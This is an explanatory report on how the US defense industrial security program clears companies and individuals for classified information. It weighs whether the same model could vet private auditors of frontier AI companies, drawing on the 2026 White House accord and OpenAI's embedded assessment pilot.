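# Security clearances for private AI auditors: the US defense industrial security model

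## Classified information, security clearances and frontier AI audits

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person or organization may have access to its secrets. The United States grants clearances outside government as well, because private companies build its weapons and satellites and write much of the software its intelligence agencies use, and their engineers need to read classified documents to do that work. They get access under the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), the US system for protecting classified information held by companies, universities and other non-government bodies. Officials clear the company as a legal entity and, separately, each employee who will handle the material.

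AI auditing, a much newer field, now has a similar problem. A handful of private organizations check whether the most capable AI models, and the companies that build them, are as safe and secure as the companies claim. These auditors need access to material that the companies guard closely. In December 2026, six AI companies told the White House that each would hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, but nobody has yet settled who may do the audits or how to vet them.

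### What counts as classified

The binding rules for companies are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), 32 CFR Part 117 of the Code of Federal Regulations, called "the NISP rule" here. Under the rule, information is classified when an official has determined that national security requires protecting it from unauthorized disclosure and has marked it accordingly. The authority to classify information comes from two sources. Executive Order 13526 (2009) covers information the government owns, commissions, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers nuclear weapons design and related matters, which it restricts regardless of who developed the information.

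The three levels differ in the harm that a leak could reasonably do to national security:

- Confidential: damage.
- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

At each level the classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage. Some material also carries extra controls, the best known being those for sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is intelligence material that requires a further approval beyond a Top Secret clearance.

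Only certain officials can classify new information. Contractors make what the Code of Federal Regulations calls derivative decisions, carrying markings over from a classified source or following a classification guide. A company therefore cannot classify its own trade secrets. The weights of a leading AI model (the billions of numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run it) would be valuable to any foreign intelligence service, but they are ordinary commercial property unless the government comes to own or control them. The government's lower tier of protection, controlled unclassified information, does not normally cover them either, because its definition excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and neither received from an agency nor created for one.

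### Three conditions for access

Under the NISP rule, an "authorized person" must have a favorable determination of eligibility, have signed an approved nondisclosure agreement, and have a need-to-know. A clearance alone therefore does not entitle anyone to read classified information.

When people say someone has a clearance, they usually mean that officials have reviewed the person's background investigation and found them eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. The nondisclosure agreement is a contract with the US government, so it survives a change of employer, and its obligations generally last for life. Need-to-know, the narrowest of the three requirements, limits a cleared person to the classified information that a particular task requires. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on missile guidance, for example, has no right to browse the files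 on submarines. Executive Order 13526 also ties need-to-know to a "lawful and authorized governmental function", so even an auditor who had passed a background check would have to identify such a function before seeing classified information if an AI company had hired them for its own purposes.

Other terms in the rule are also broad. "Access" means the ability and opportunity to learn classified information, so the rule covers a contract whose staff don't need classified information but could see or overhear it despite reasonable physical barriers. A "classified contract" can be a license or a grant as well as a purchase. The rule applies to educational and other non-government bodies as it does to commercial ones, so a nonprofit audit organization with access to classified information would come under the same basic regime as a defense manufacturer.

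### Where the program came from and who runs it

For years the Defense Department cleared company staff with little legal authority. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled in *Greene v. McElroy* that neither Congress nor the president had authorized the department to revoke an aeronautical engineer's clearance based on statements from informants he had no chance to confront. Losing the clearance had in effect ended his career. President Eisenhower supplied the missing authority in February 1960 with Executive Order 10865, on safeguarding classified information within industry. The order also gave contractor employees a written statement of reasons and a chance for a hearing before a final denial.

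Agencies kept writing separate rules for another three decades, and a company with several government customers could have to follow several sets of them. In January 1993, President George H. W. Bush signed Executive Order 12829, which created the NISP as a single program to replace these separate rules. The program's detailed requirements were in an operating manual, the NISPOM, until the Defense Department turned it into a federal regulation, published in December 2020. The regulation took effect on February 24, 2021, and contractors had six months to comply with nearly all of it.

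Five "cognizant security agencies" now run the program, each for the companies under its authority: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. Defense is by far the largest and works through the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees about 12,500 cleared facilities and runs most of the government's background investigations. The number of cleared people is harder to state for 2026, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted roughly 4.2 million in October 2019. That total covers civil servants and members of the armed forces as well as contractor staff, and it includes people who were eligible for access but did not have it at the time.

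The bodies that audit AI companies are tiny by comparison, and the word "audit" has only recently acquired a definite meaning in their field.

### What a frontier AI audit is

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous check by an outside party on a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI. The auditor verifies the company's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks are based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Systems count as "frontier" if they are no more than a year behind the best in existence.

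The access requirement exists because public information is too limited. Most outside assessments of AI still rely on public products and documents, which usually don't reveal the exact conditions of a safety test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Much else is never made public, and a model can do harm inside the company before release or without ever being released. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organization, including how it uses its own models, protects them from theft and makes safety decisions. The material they list includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

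How much of this an auditor sees depends on the level of assurance. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice, in which the auditor leans heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly to the properties of a particular system.
- AAL-2 brings more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a more rounded view of risk across the company.
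- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, with fewer assumptions taken on trust and a wider view of systems and processes; it is not yet technically or organizationally feasible.
- AAL-4, also out of reach for now, would let the auditor rule out any materially significant deception by the company.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2, in the near term, for the companies closest to the state of the art. Its contributors included staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments. The levels therefore partly reflect auditors' own views of what they should be doing, although the paper makes clear that contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim. Its basic point about access is still hard to dispute, because an auditor who has to rely on a company's account of what happened in training cannot tell whether the company is honest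 or lying carefully.

The more access auditors have, the more information they could leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing certain material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement, which is effectively a need-to-know rule. For material too sensitive even for that, they suggest an AI system might analyze it and pass on a summary. They also propose an accreditation program for auditors, with tiered certificates, and an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants of US listed companies. Neither was in place when the White House made outside auditors part of its AI policy.

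### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI. (The government's later statements name SpaceX in place of xAI.) The document is two pages long. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should, it provides, have four layers of control:

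1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
2. an internal team that checks that the controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing from outside;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes what they find.

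The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. It also contained no dates until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet its December commitment by signing a contract, even if no audit had taken place.

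Stan identifies the chair of the task force as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton's office is one of the five cognizant security agencies, and the director sets clearance policy for the whole executive branch. He convened the AI companies about their auditors, yet the published commitments contain no vetting requirement. The government does examine some models itself before release, under a separate framework. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) traces that framework's development to a June 2026 executive order and a group led by the National Security Agency. The auditors in the accord, however, are private hires.

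### Who vets the auditors now

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with work of very different rigor. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but the accord does lack these definitions, and the December milestones did not add them.

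In September, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported political attacks on several existing evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a great deal of money into AI safety. These critics worry more about an auditor's loyalties than its technical skill. Background investigators look for loyalties to foreign powers, so a clearance probably would not satisfy people who object to a movement.

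In practice, the company under audit does the vetting. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company presents the arrangement as meeting its commitments under the accord. The assessors get some of the internal resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a six-person team that will work inside the company for four months.

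Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. OpenAI must review and approve each staff member Transluce sends, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Those who pass will work on site for six weeks, using devices OpenAI provides, with access to a handful of models (at least one unreleased) and to the models' raw written reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about the unreleased models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

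OpenAI's pilot already has a clearance system of sorts, with a screening step, a promise of confidentiality and access limited to the task. Unlike the defense system, it leaves the decision to the company being audited, and Transluce has published no criteria for the screening. Under the NISP, the government decides whom to trust by published standards, and a contractor's employee who is refused a clearance can contest the decision. Auditors who pass OpenAI's screening still do not get full access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that the two levels of access are not comparable.

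An AI company has legitimate reasons to be careful about who gets access to its models, but it also has an interest in keeping out the auditor most likely to embarrass it. Outsiders cannot tell which motive is behind a refusal, and vetting by someone other than the company would help them do so. Auditors need access to secrets to do their work, and the defense industrial security program is the best-known US system for trusting private individuals with secrets. The question is whether that program, or one modeled on it, could clear frontier AI auditors without compromising their independence.

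## How a company obtains a facility clearance

A facility clearance is held by a company, separately from its employees' own clearances, and despite the name it does not require a secure building. Section 117.9 of the NISP rule, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR), describes the process. The formal term is "entity eligibility determination" because officials, usually at DCSA, decide whether the company is eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level.

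To get a clearance and to keep it, a company must meet these main conditions:

- It needs classified information for a legitimate purpose of the US government or a foreign government.
- It exists under US law, whether federal, state, territorial or tribal, and is located in the United States or its territories.
- It has a record of integrity and lawful conduct in business.
- The holders of three senior posts have personal clearances, and there are enough cleared staff to run a security program.
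- No foreign party has so much power over it that clearing it would be inconsistent with the national interest.
- It poses no other unacceptable risk to national security.

DCSA judges the last two case by case, and the rule has no numerical test for either.

### Finding a sponsor

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government contracting agency or a company that already has a clearance must sponsor it. The sponsor can act at any stage of the contracting process where the company needs classified information to take part, including while it is bidding for the contract. For example, a large defense manufacturer might sponsor a small software firm that it wants as a subcontractor on a missile program. The access must serve a government need, so the manufacturer could not sponsor the same firm for purely commercial work.

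This requirement stops companies from collecting clearances as a mark of quality. They are also not allowed to mention a clearance in their advertising, except to say that a job requires a personal one. The requirement also disadvantages newcomers, because a firm without a clearance may struggle to win the classified work that would justify one. AI auditors would have a further problem because their clients are private companies.

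A prime contractor needs a facility clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even if only the subcontractors will see classified information. If a company has a parent, DCSA assesses the two separately and decides whether the parent also needs a clearance. If it does, the parent's clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. A joint venture can qualify only if it is a legal entity in its own right, so a contract between two partners is not enough. For security purposes, the Code of Federal Regulations treats a self-employed consultant as an employee of the contractor who hires them, and DCSA decides when the consultant must also go through the facility clearance process.

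### The application package

The sponsor submits a package explaining why the company needs access. The company submits its own package, which covers its business structure and key managers and includes Standard Form 328, the "Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests", on which it discloses its foreign ties. A "yes" on the form leads DCSA to assess how much the foreign connection matters and what, if anything, the company must do about it, but is not itself disqualifying.

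The form can be a lot of work. Company representatives raised it in March 2026 at a meeting of the program's policy advisory committee, which includes both officials and contractors. According to the minutes (NISPPAC, 2026), one representative, Jane Dinkel, said a question about agreements with foreign persons was so broad that answering it took months of internal coordination over irrelevant commercial arrangements. Her complaint concerned the version of the form that became mandatory for new applications in May 2025.

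In early 2023, DCSA was rejecting more than 50 percent of sponsorship packages and 70 percent of packages for initial or upgraded clearances, according to agency statistics in a law firm's alert that JD Supra republished. The average sponsorship package went through 1.93 rounds of review and the average company package 2.5. The usual faults were missing, incorrect or incomplete information, so the rates reflect poor paperwork more than doubts about the companies. The rates don't show how many applicants eventually gave up or lost their place.

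DCSA responded by giving companies fewer attempts before removing them from its queue (McAllister, Friedman and colleagues, 2023, *DCSA Updates Facility Security Clearance Package Submission Procedures*). Contractors now have one chance to correct a package that DCSA returns. Better instructions might have helped more. A 2026 study by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, lists changes companies requested to the handbook that explains the process. DCSA told the advisory committee in March that a new handbook was in draft and should reduce rework and rejections among first-time applicants.

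Companies must also submit key managers' background questionnaires and fingerprints by day 45, counting weekends and holidays, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on the job board ClearedJobs.Net. The guide also says that DCSA puts a company's own responsiveness first among the factors that determine how long a case takes.

### Which managers need clearances

Every cleared company must fill three posts with people who have personal clearances at the company's own level. eCFR's *Procedures*, section 117.7 of the rule, describes their duties:

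- The **senior management official** has ultimate authority over the facility's operations, and is usually the chief executive or someone close to it. This person must stay fully informed about the classified work and cannot delegate accountability for it.
- The **facility security officer** supervises the day-to-day measures that protect classified information.
- The **insider threat program senior official** runs the program for spotting employees who might misuse their access.

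All three must be US citizens, except in rare cases under a limited clearance, and each goes through the same kind of background investigation as any other applicant. In a small company, one person can hold more than one of the posts. If the company will process classified information on its own computers, it must also appoint a cleared manager for those systems.

DCSA then looks at everyone else with power over the company, such as majority shareholders and other officials who can influence its management or classified work. It can require these people to get clearances or let the company exclude them from classified information. To exclude a director, the board passes a formal resolution and sends DCSA a copy. The resolution must affirm that the director does not need classified information, will not have it and can be kept away from it, and that the director's position would not allow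 them to harm the company's work on classified contracts. A company can use a similar resolution to exclude someone with a Secret clearance from Top Secret material only.

Exclusion makes the system workable for companies with large boards or outside investors, but a company cannot honestly adopt an exclusion resolution for a director who shapes its classified work.

If a cleared company appoints a new chief executive, the board can exclude that person from access to classified information until their clearance is granted, provided that a cleared employee can carry out the executive's security duties in the meantime. The company cannot do this for the security officer or the insider threat official, because cleared people must hold those posts at all times.

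### Approval to store classified material

A company with a facility clearance needs a separate approval to keep classified material on its premises, and most cleared facilities operate without one. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by the audit agency of Congress, there are about 8,000 of these "access elsewhere" facilities, well over half of DCSA's total. Their staff see classified material only at government sites or other cleared contractors' premises.

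A company that stores classified material must use a government-approved safe, a vault built to a federal standard, or an "open storage area", a room secure enough for classified items to stay outside a safe. Staff check everything at the end of the working day. If the company uses alarms as extra protection, DCSA must approve them before installation, and people with Secret clearances must monitor them. The company must normally inventory Top Secret material every year and number every copy, and two authorized people must take part in destroying it.

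Secure rooms are slow to set up. Christopher Stolkey, speaking for the industry's physical security group, told the advisory committee in March 2026 that accrediting a facility was taking 12 to 18 months. The minutes give no dollar figure for a secure room, but another industry representative described purpose-built facilities as expensive for small contractors and universities. Stolkey warned that a new government tool that assesses whether equipment emits readable signals tended to rate every scenario "high risk", which would force companies to overspend on refitting their buildings. Classified computer systems need their own authorization, which was taking DCSA 64 days on average.

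Two recent changes should make storage easier. Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas by following DCSA's procedures. Congress has also set up a pilot program that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's shared systems. According to NISPPAC, a Defense Department official expected such services to resolve up to 70 percent of the issues in the MITRE study. The forecast comes from a supporter of the idea, but it suggests that many of the program's difficulties arise because each company has to build its own secure infrastructure.

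### Interim and limited clearances

DCSA may, entirely at its discretion, grant a company an interim clearance while investigations are under way. If DCSA withdraws the temporary eligibility of a manager whose clearance the company depends on, the company must remove that person from the post or lose its interim clearance. The manager cannot appeal the withdrawal.

A limited clearance covers only a single, closely defined contract or circumstance, and only the classified information of the agency that requested it. A cleared company cannot sponsor one, so the agency has to make the request, explain why the need is compelling and why the clearance should be limited, and formally accept the risk. DCSA will confirm the clearance only to that agency, so the company cannot use it to get work from another agency. The limits on access apply to all the company's employees, whatever their citizenship.

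A separate type of limited clearance exists for companies that are under foreign influence and cannot or will not take the usual steps to reduce it. The contracting agency must confirm that access is essential to the contract, and the United States must usually have an industrial security agreement with the relevant foreign country. The Code of Federal Regulations then allows managers other than the facility security officer to be citizens of that country, if its government has given security assurances about them. A company that a foreign government owns or controls cannot get this clearance if the work requires the most sensitive categories of information.

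### How a clearance ends

An ordinary facility clearance has no expiry date, but if a company no longer needs access, DCSA can terminate the clearance after consulting the agencies involved, or the company can request termination itself. Such a termination implies no wrongdoing, but the rule means that a company cannot keep a clearance in reserve for years in the hope of future work.

Invalidation is closer to a suspension. The company cannot bid for or win new classified contracts, although it may continue with existing ones if the contracting agency agrees. DCSA can also revoke the clearance of a company that is unable or unwilling to protect classified information. After a termination or revocation, the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as DCSA instructs.

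### Reporting, inspections and insider threats

Once cleared, a company has many reporting duties. It must promptly tell the FBI in writing about any actual, probable or possible espionage, sabotage or terrorism at its sites. It must also tell DCSA about suspicious approaches to cleared staff, changes in ownership or key managers, and signs of impending bankruptcy.

Companies must also report adverse information about their own cleared employees, such as evidence that someone's judgment or honesty has become doubtful. Rumor and innuendo do not count as adverse information. The duty to report continues even if the employee leaves. Courts have held that a company may not be liable for defamation over reports that the government requires it to make. This duty makes employers part of the government's system for watching cleared people, which is a considerable change for a firm used to keeping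 personnel matters confidential.

If classified information may have been lost or exposed, the company must start an inquiry immediately. If the inquiry confirms the problem, the company sends DCSA an initial report, then a final one that names the people primarily responsible and describes any discipline and corrective action. Each company must have a graduated scale of penalties for employees who break the rules.

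The insider threat program is meant to catch problems earlier. The company combines relevant information, which may include personnel, security and cybersecurity records, to see whether an employee may be misusing access or is likely to. Cleared employees need training on insider threats before they first see classified information and every year afterward. DCSA guidance (2026) specifies that the official in charge must have the authority to manage the program, so a company cannot give the job to a junior employee who lacks it.

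Each year the company inspects its own security program, and its senior management official certifies to DCSA in writing that the inspection took place and that management has corrected the problems found. DCSA also reviews the company itself, usually with notice but sometimes without. Its staff may examine all areas under the company's control, and a company that refuses to take part cannot keep its clearance.

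DCSA's inspectors have more facilities than they can review on schedule. Defense Department guidance sets a general baseline of one review every 12 or 18 months, but in fiscal year 2023 DCSA completed 3,618 reviews for the 9,611 facilities it was responsible for. Completed reviews rose to 4,634 in fiscal 2025, when DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security. GAO reports that for every year a review is late, DCSA officials have found 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities.

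DCSA recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal 2025. Most came from contractors' own reports and involved "data spills", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. The count depends heavily on companies reporting themselves, though it looks small given the number of cleared facilities. Of the weaknesses that reviews found in companies' security programs during the same period, 1,032 were still open in September 2025. The largest categories were procedures and training.

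Oversight is particularly limited at facilities that hold no classified material. DCSA set up a central office in 2019 to oversee many of them and reduce the workload of its regional staff. All 12 of GAO's focus groups with regional staff said this office had too few people and did little to reduce risk. These facilities are less attractive targets for theft, but their employees still know classified information.

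### Foreign ownership, control or influence

The NISP rule allows foreign investors, who are common in US technology companies, but is meant to prevent them from using their position to reach classified information or interfere with classified work. The test is whether a foreign party has the power to direct or decide matters affecting the company's management or operations in a way that could lead to such access or interference. This power can be indirect, and it can matter even if nobody has used it.

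The definition of a foreign interest covers foreign governments, businesses organized under foreign law and any person who is not a US citizen or national. A founder who has lived in California on a green card for twenty years therefore counts as a foreign interest.

To decide whether a company is under FOCI, and how serious the matter is, DCSA weighs the following factors together:

- any record of economic or government espionage against US targets;
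- enforcement actions against the company for transferring technology without permission;
- its compliance with US laws, regulations and contracts;
- the type and sensitivity of the information it would see;
- the source and extent of the foreign interest, including who ultimately owns the company;
- relevant security agreements between governments;
- any ownership or control by a foreign government;
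- anything else that shows a foreign party could influence the company.

How serious a 10 percent stake is therefore depends on the company. If DCSA finds that an applicant is under FOCI, it must treat the company as ineligible until suitable protections are in place. The eCFR text allows DCSA and the company to negotiate those protections. A company that already has a clearance may keep it while it negotiates in good faith, as long as there is no sign that classified information is at risk. If the talks fail, DCSA will invalidate the clearance, and if no measure can remove the danger, it will revoke the clearance.

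A company with no foreign shareholders can still be open to foreign influence if it depends on a loan from a foreign bank, a contract with a foreign customer or a large share of its income from one foreign country. DCSA can ask such a company to change or end the loan or contract, find other sources of income, resolve problem debts or show that it could survive without the foreign money. It can also require the company to separate its classified work, physically or organizationally, from the rest of its business. For a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, funding and contracts are likely to matter much more than ownership.

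### The remedies for foreign ownership

When the problem is foreign ownership, the Code of Federal Regulations describes five main remedies. The table orders them by how much the foreign owner gives up.

| Remedy | Typical situation | What the foreign owner keeps | Effect on the company's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Minority investor with no right to a board seat | Shares and votes | None |
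| Security control agreement | Investor does not control the company but has a right to board representation | Shares, votes and board representation | None |
| Special security agreement | Foreign party effectively owns or controls the company | Shares and a minority voice on the board | Usually needs an extra decision for the most sensitive information |
| Proxy agreement | As above | Title to the shares and a say in a few major decisions, but not the votes | None |
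| Voting trust | As above | Financial benefit and a say in a few major decisions, but neither title nor votes | None |

A board resolution is the least restrictive way to address foreign ownership. In it, the directors identify the foreign shareholder and its holding, acknowledge the company's security obligations, and certify that the shareholder will have no unauthorized access to classified information. They must certify every year that the arrangement still works.

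Under a special security agreement, a controlling foreign owner keeps a direct voice in running the company but cannot have a majority on the board. Because the owner's influence remains considerable, the company normally needs a national interest determination before it can see "proscribed" information, which includes Top Secret material, SCI, material from special access programs, communications security material and restricted nuclear data. DCSA must find that giving the company access is consistent with US national security interests. For some categories another agency must agree: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for SCI, the Department of Energy for nuclear data and the National Security Agency for communications security. A determination can cover a whole program or a single contract. In some circumstances a company does not need a determination.

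Proxy agreements and voting trusts remove the need for that decision by taking the owner out of the company's management. Under a proxy agreement, US citizens with clearances exercise the owner's votes. Under a voting trust, the owner also transfers legal title to the shares to trustees. In both cases the proxy holders or trustees join the board and run the company independently, although the agreement may still require the owner's approval for a merger, the sale or mortgage of major assets, dissolution or bankruptcy. The remedies that take the most control from the owner therefore put the fewest limits on a foreign-controlled company's classified work. An owner who bought the company to manage it may reasonably prefer a special security agreement and accept the restrictions.

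### A worked example

Suppose a software company in Virginia has five directors. Its American founders own 80 percent of the voting shares, and a Danish venture fund owns the other 20 percent and has the right to appoint one director. A Navy office wants the company to work on a Secret project and sponsors it for a clearance.

The company discloses the fund's shares, board seat and investment agreement on Standard Form 328. DCSA then looks at who owns or controls the fund, whether any foreign government has invested in it and how sensitive the Navy project is. The fund's director, one of five, cannot decide anything alone but can influence the board's decisions. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that a foreign interest of 5 percent or more can require a formal remedy even if the investor does not control the company.

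A board resolution would not normally be enough here, because it is meant for investors who have no right to a board seat. The company would probably need a security control agreement instead. The fund would keep its shares and its director, who could still discuss sales, hiring and the budget, but the board would formally exclude that director from classified information.

The company must also add at least one outside director, who must be a US citizen living in the United States, hold a clearance at the company's level, and have had no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or the fund. The outside director and the founders on the board who are company officers and have clearances form a permanent government security committee. The facility security officer advises the committee, and management needs the agreement of the committee's chair to appoint or replace that officer.

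The company then writes a technology control plan explaining how it will keep foreign visitors and employees away from information they are not allowed to see. DCSA may also ask for an electronic communications plan showing how the company's networks stay separate from the fund's. The company and the fund generally could not share an office if the fund were the company's foreign parent or an affiliate. DCSA meets with the security committee every year, and the committee's chair reports on how the company has carried out the agreement, including any breaches.

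The result would depend on the terms of the investment. If the fund gave up its right to a board seat, a resolution might be enough. If it kept the seat and also had a veto over important board decisions, DCSA might want something stronger than a security control agreement, even though the fund still owned only 20 percent. If the fund bought out the founders, the company would have to tell DCSA when negotiations for the purchase began, and choose between a special security agreement and one of the arrangements that take away the owner's votes.

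Smaller changes, such as a large loan from a Danish bank, could also lead DCSA to look at the company again. At the March meeting, Dinkel asked for more than the current 30 days to report significant foreign changes, because companies often need longer to collect the details. To speed up its own work, DCSA (2026) aims in its strategic plan for fiscal years 2026 to 2028 to put any required remedy in place within an average of 45 days after a company's selection or a decision about the risk.

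### Ownership checks without a clearance

The government is extending some of these checks to companies that may never see anything classified. Section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 requires the Defense Department to examine the foreign ties of companies with unclassified contracts worth $5 million or more, with an exemption for most commercial products and services. DoD (2024) made this department policy and assigned responsibility for assessing who really owns the contractors. A proposed contracting rule would implement the requirement. In its comments, a council of defense industry associations supports the department's aim of protecting national security and sensitive data (CODSIA 2026).

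ISI, a security compliance vendor, reports that in June 2026 DCSA was preparing for the contracting changes to arrive by October 1. Under the new process, DCSA would have 25 working days to complete its assessment. It could then accept the risk, ask for a remedy or recommend against giving the company the contract. A company could therefore go through a government review of its foreign ties without a clearance sponsor, cleared managers or access to classified information.

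## How an individual obtains and keeps a personnel clearance

Suppose the software company in Virginia has its facility clearance and is ready to start the Navy's Secret project. Some of its managers already have clearances, because the company needed them to get its own. The rest of its staff may not read anything classified until DCSA has found them eligible. An engineer there must answer a long questionnaire, go through a background investigation and wait for an official decision. The government will then keep checking on her for as long as she stays eligible.

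### The employer's request

Like a company, a person cannot apply for their own clearance. The employer requests it after determining that access to classified information is essential to the person's work on a classified contract. The employer can request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, so a prime contractor cannot request them for a subcontractor's staff. The employer also cannot give anyone access above the level of its own facility clearance.

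The Code of Federal Regulations allows a company to request clearances only for "the minimum number of employees and consultants necessary for operational efficiency", and not to build up "a cache of cleared employees". If the Virginia company's current project needs six cleared engineers, it should request about six, even if having twenty would let it staff its next Navy contract quickly. Under the same rule, an audit firm could not have a pool of auditors cleared before it had work for them.

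The company can start the process before a new hire's first day if it has committed in writing to employ the person and the person has accepted in writing. The job must begin within 45 days of the person being found eligible.

Applicants who say they are US citizens must prove it with original or certified documents, such as a birth certificate, a naturalization certificate, or a current or expired passport. Non-citizens, including green card holders, cannot get an ordinary clearance, and companies must make every effort to keep them out of jobs that may require access to classified information. In rare cases, DCSA can grant a non-citizen a limited access authorization. It can do so only if the person has unique or unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently needs, no cleared or clearable US citizen is readily available, and a senior official at the contracting agency approves.

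Even then, the authorization excludes all Top Secret information and all intelligence information. It also excludes communications security material, nuclear data protected by the Atomic Energy Act, classified information from other governments, and anything US officials have not approved for release to the person's own country.

### The questionnaire and the investigation

The engineer fills in Standard Form 86 (SF 86), the "Questionnaire for National Security Positions", online. It covers where she has lived and worked, her relatives, foreign contacts and travel, finances, drug use, police record and some mental health matters. The facility security officer or another designated employee checks that the form is complete, but may not use its contents for any other purpose or share them within the company, including with her manager. The company also submits her fingerprints.

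The government is replacing three vetting forms, in use for over 30 years, with a simpler Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform. DCSA began using the questionnaire in April 2026 but collected only a little over 300 in the third quarter of the fiscal year. The council plans to use it for all vetting by September 2027.

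Confidential and Secret clearances require the same tier of investigation, while Top Secret and SCI require a more thorough one. Investigators use automated record checks wherever they can and focus any interviews on the areas that matter to the decision. They don't repeat earlier work whose result is unlikely to have changed, such as confirming a degree.

DCSA is responsible for 85 percent of federal clearance decisions (DCSA, *Personnel Vetting (PV)*, 2025) and has started to automate parts of the work. An official describes using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human (DiMolfetta, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, 2026).

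### Temporary eligibility

DCSA can grant temporary eligibility, formerly called an interim clearance, before the investigation ends, but only if it has no adverse information that calls the applicant's eligibility into question. Temporary eligibility lasts up to a year unless DCSA approves an extension. Temporary Secret eligibility does not cover nuclear data, communications security material or NATO information, and non-citizens cannot receive temporary eligibility. If damaging information emerges later, DCSA can withdraw temporary eligibility, and the applicant has no right of appeal.

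*Security Clearance Denial Rates*, Jones's analysis for ClearedJobs.Net, examines figures on the risk of interim clearances from a letter that the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, sent to Congress in October 2017. Of 486 contractor staff denied clearances that year, 165 had already received interim ones. In 151 of those cases, the person had an existing problem that they had not disclosed and that the initial checks had missed. The letter doesn't give the total number of interim clearances, so these figures cannot show how often the practice goes wrong, but they show how much early access depends on the applicant's honesty.

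### The 13 guidelines

After the investigation, trained officials called adjudicators weigh the findings. They apply the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) of the Security Executive Agent, who is the director of national intelligence. These guidelines, usually called SEAD 4, set one standard for civil servants, members of the armed forces and contractor staff. The table shows only a few of the concerns under each guideline.

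| Guideline | Examples of what may count against an applicant |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Supporting espionage, terrorism or the violent overthrow of the government |
| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, friends or property abroad that expose the person to pressure |
| C. Foreign preference | Serving another country's interests against those of the United States |
| D. Sexual behavior | Criminal conduct, or conduct that leaves the person open to blackmail |
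| E. Personal conduct | Lying on the questionnaire, breaking rules repeatedly |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, unfiled tax returns, unexplained wealth |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drunk driving, drinking at work, binge drinking that impairs judgment |
| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Illegal drug use, misuse of prescription drugs |
| I. Psychological conditions | A condition that impairs judgment, failure to follow treatment for it |
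| J. Criminal conduct | An offense, even one that never led to charges |
| K. Handling protected information | Leaking or mishandling government or company secrets |
| L. Outside activities | Work for a foreign body that conflicts with security duties |
| M. Use of information technology | Breaking into a computer system, installing forbidden software |

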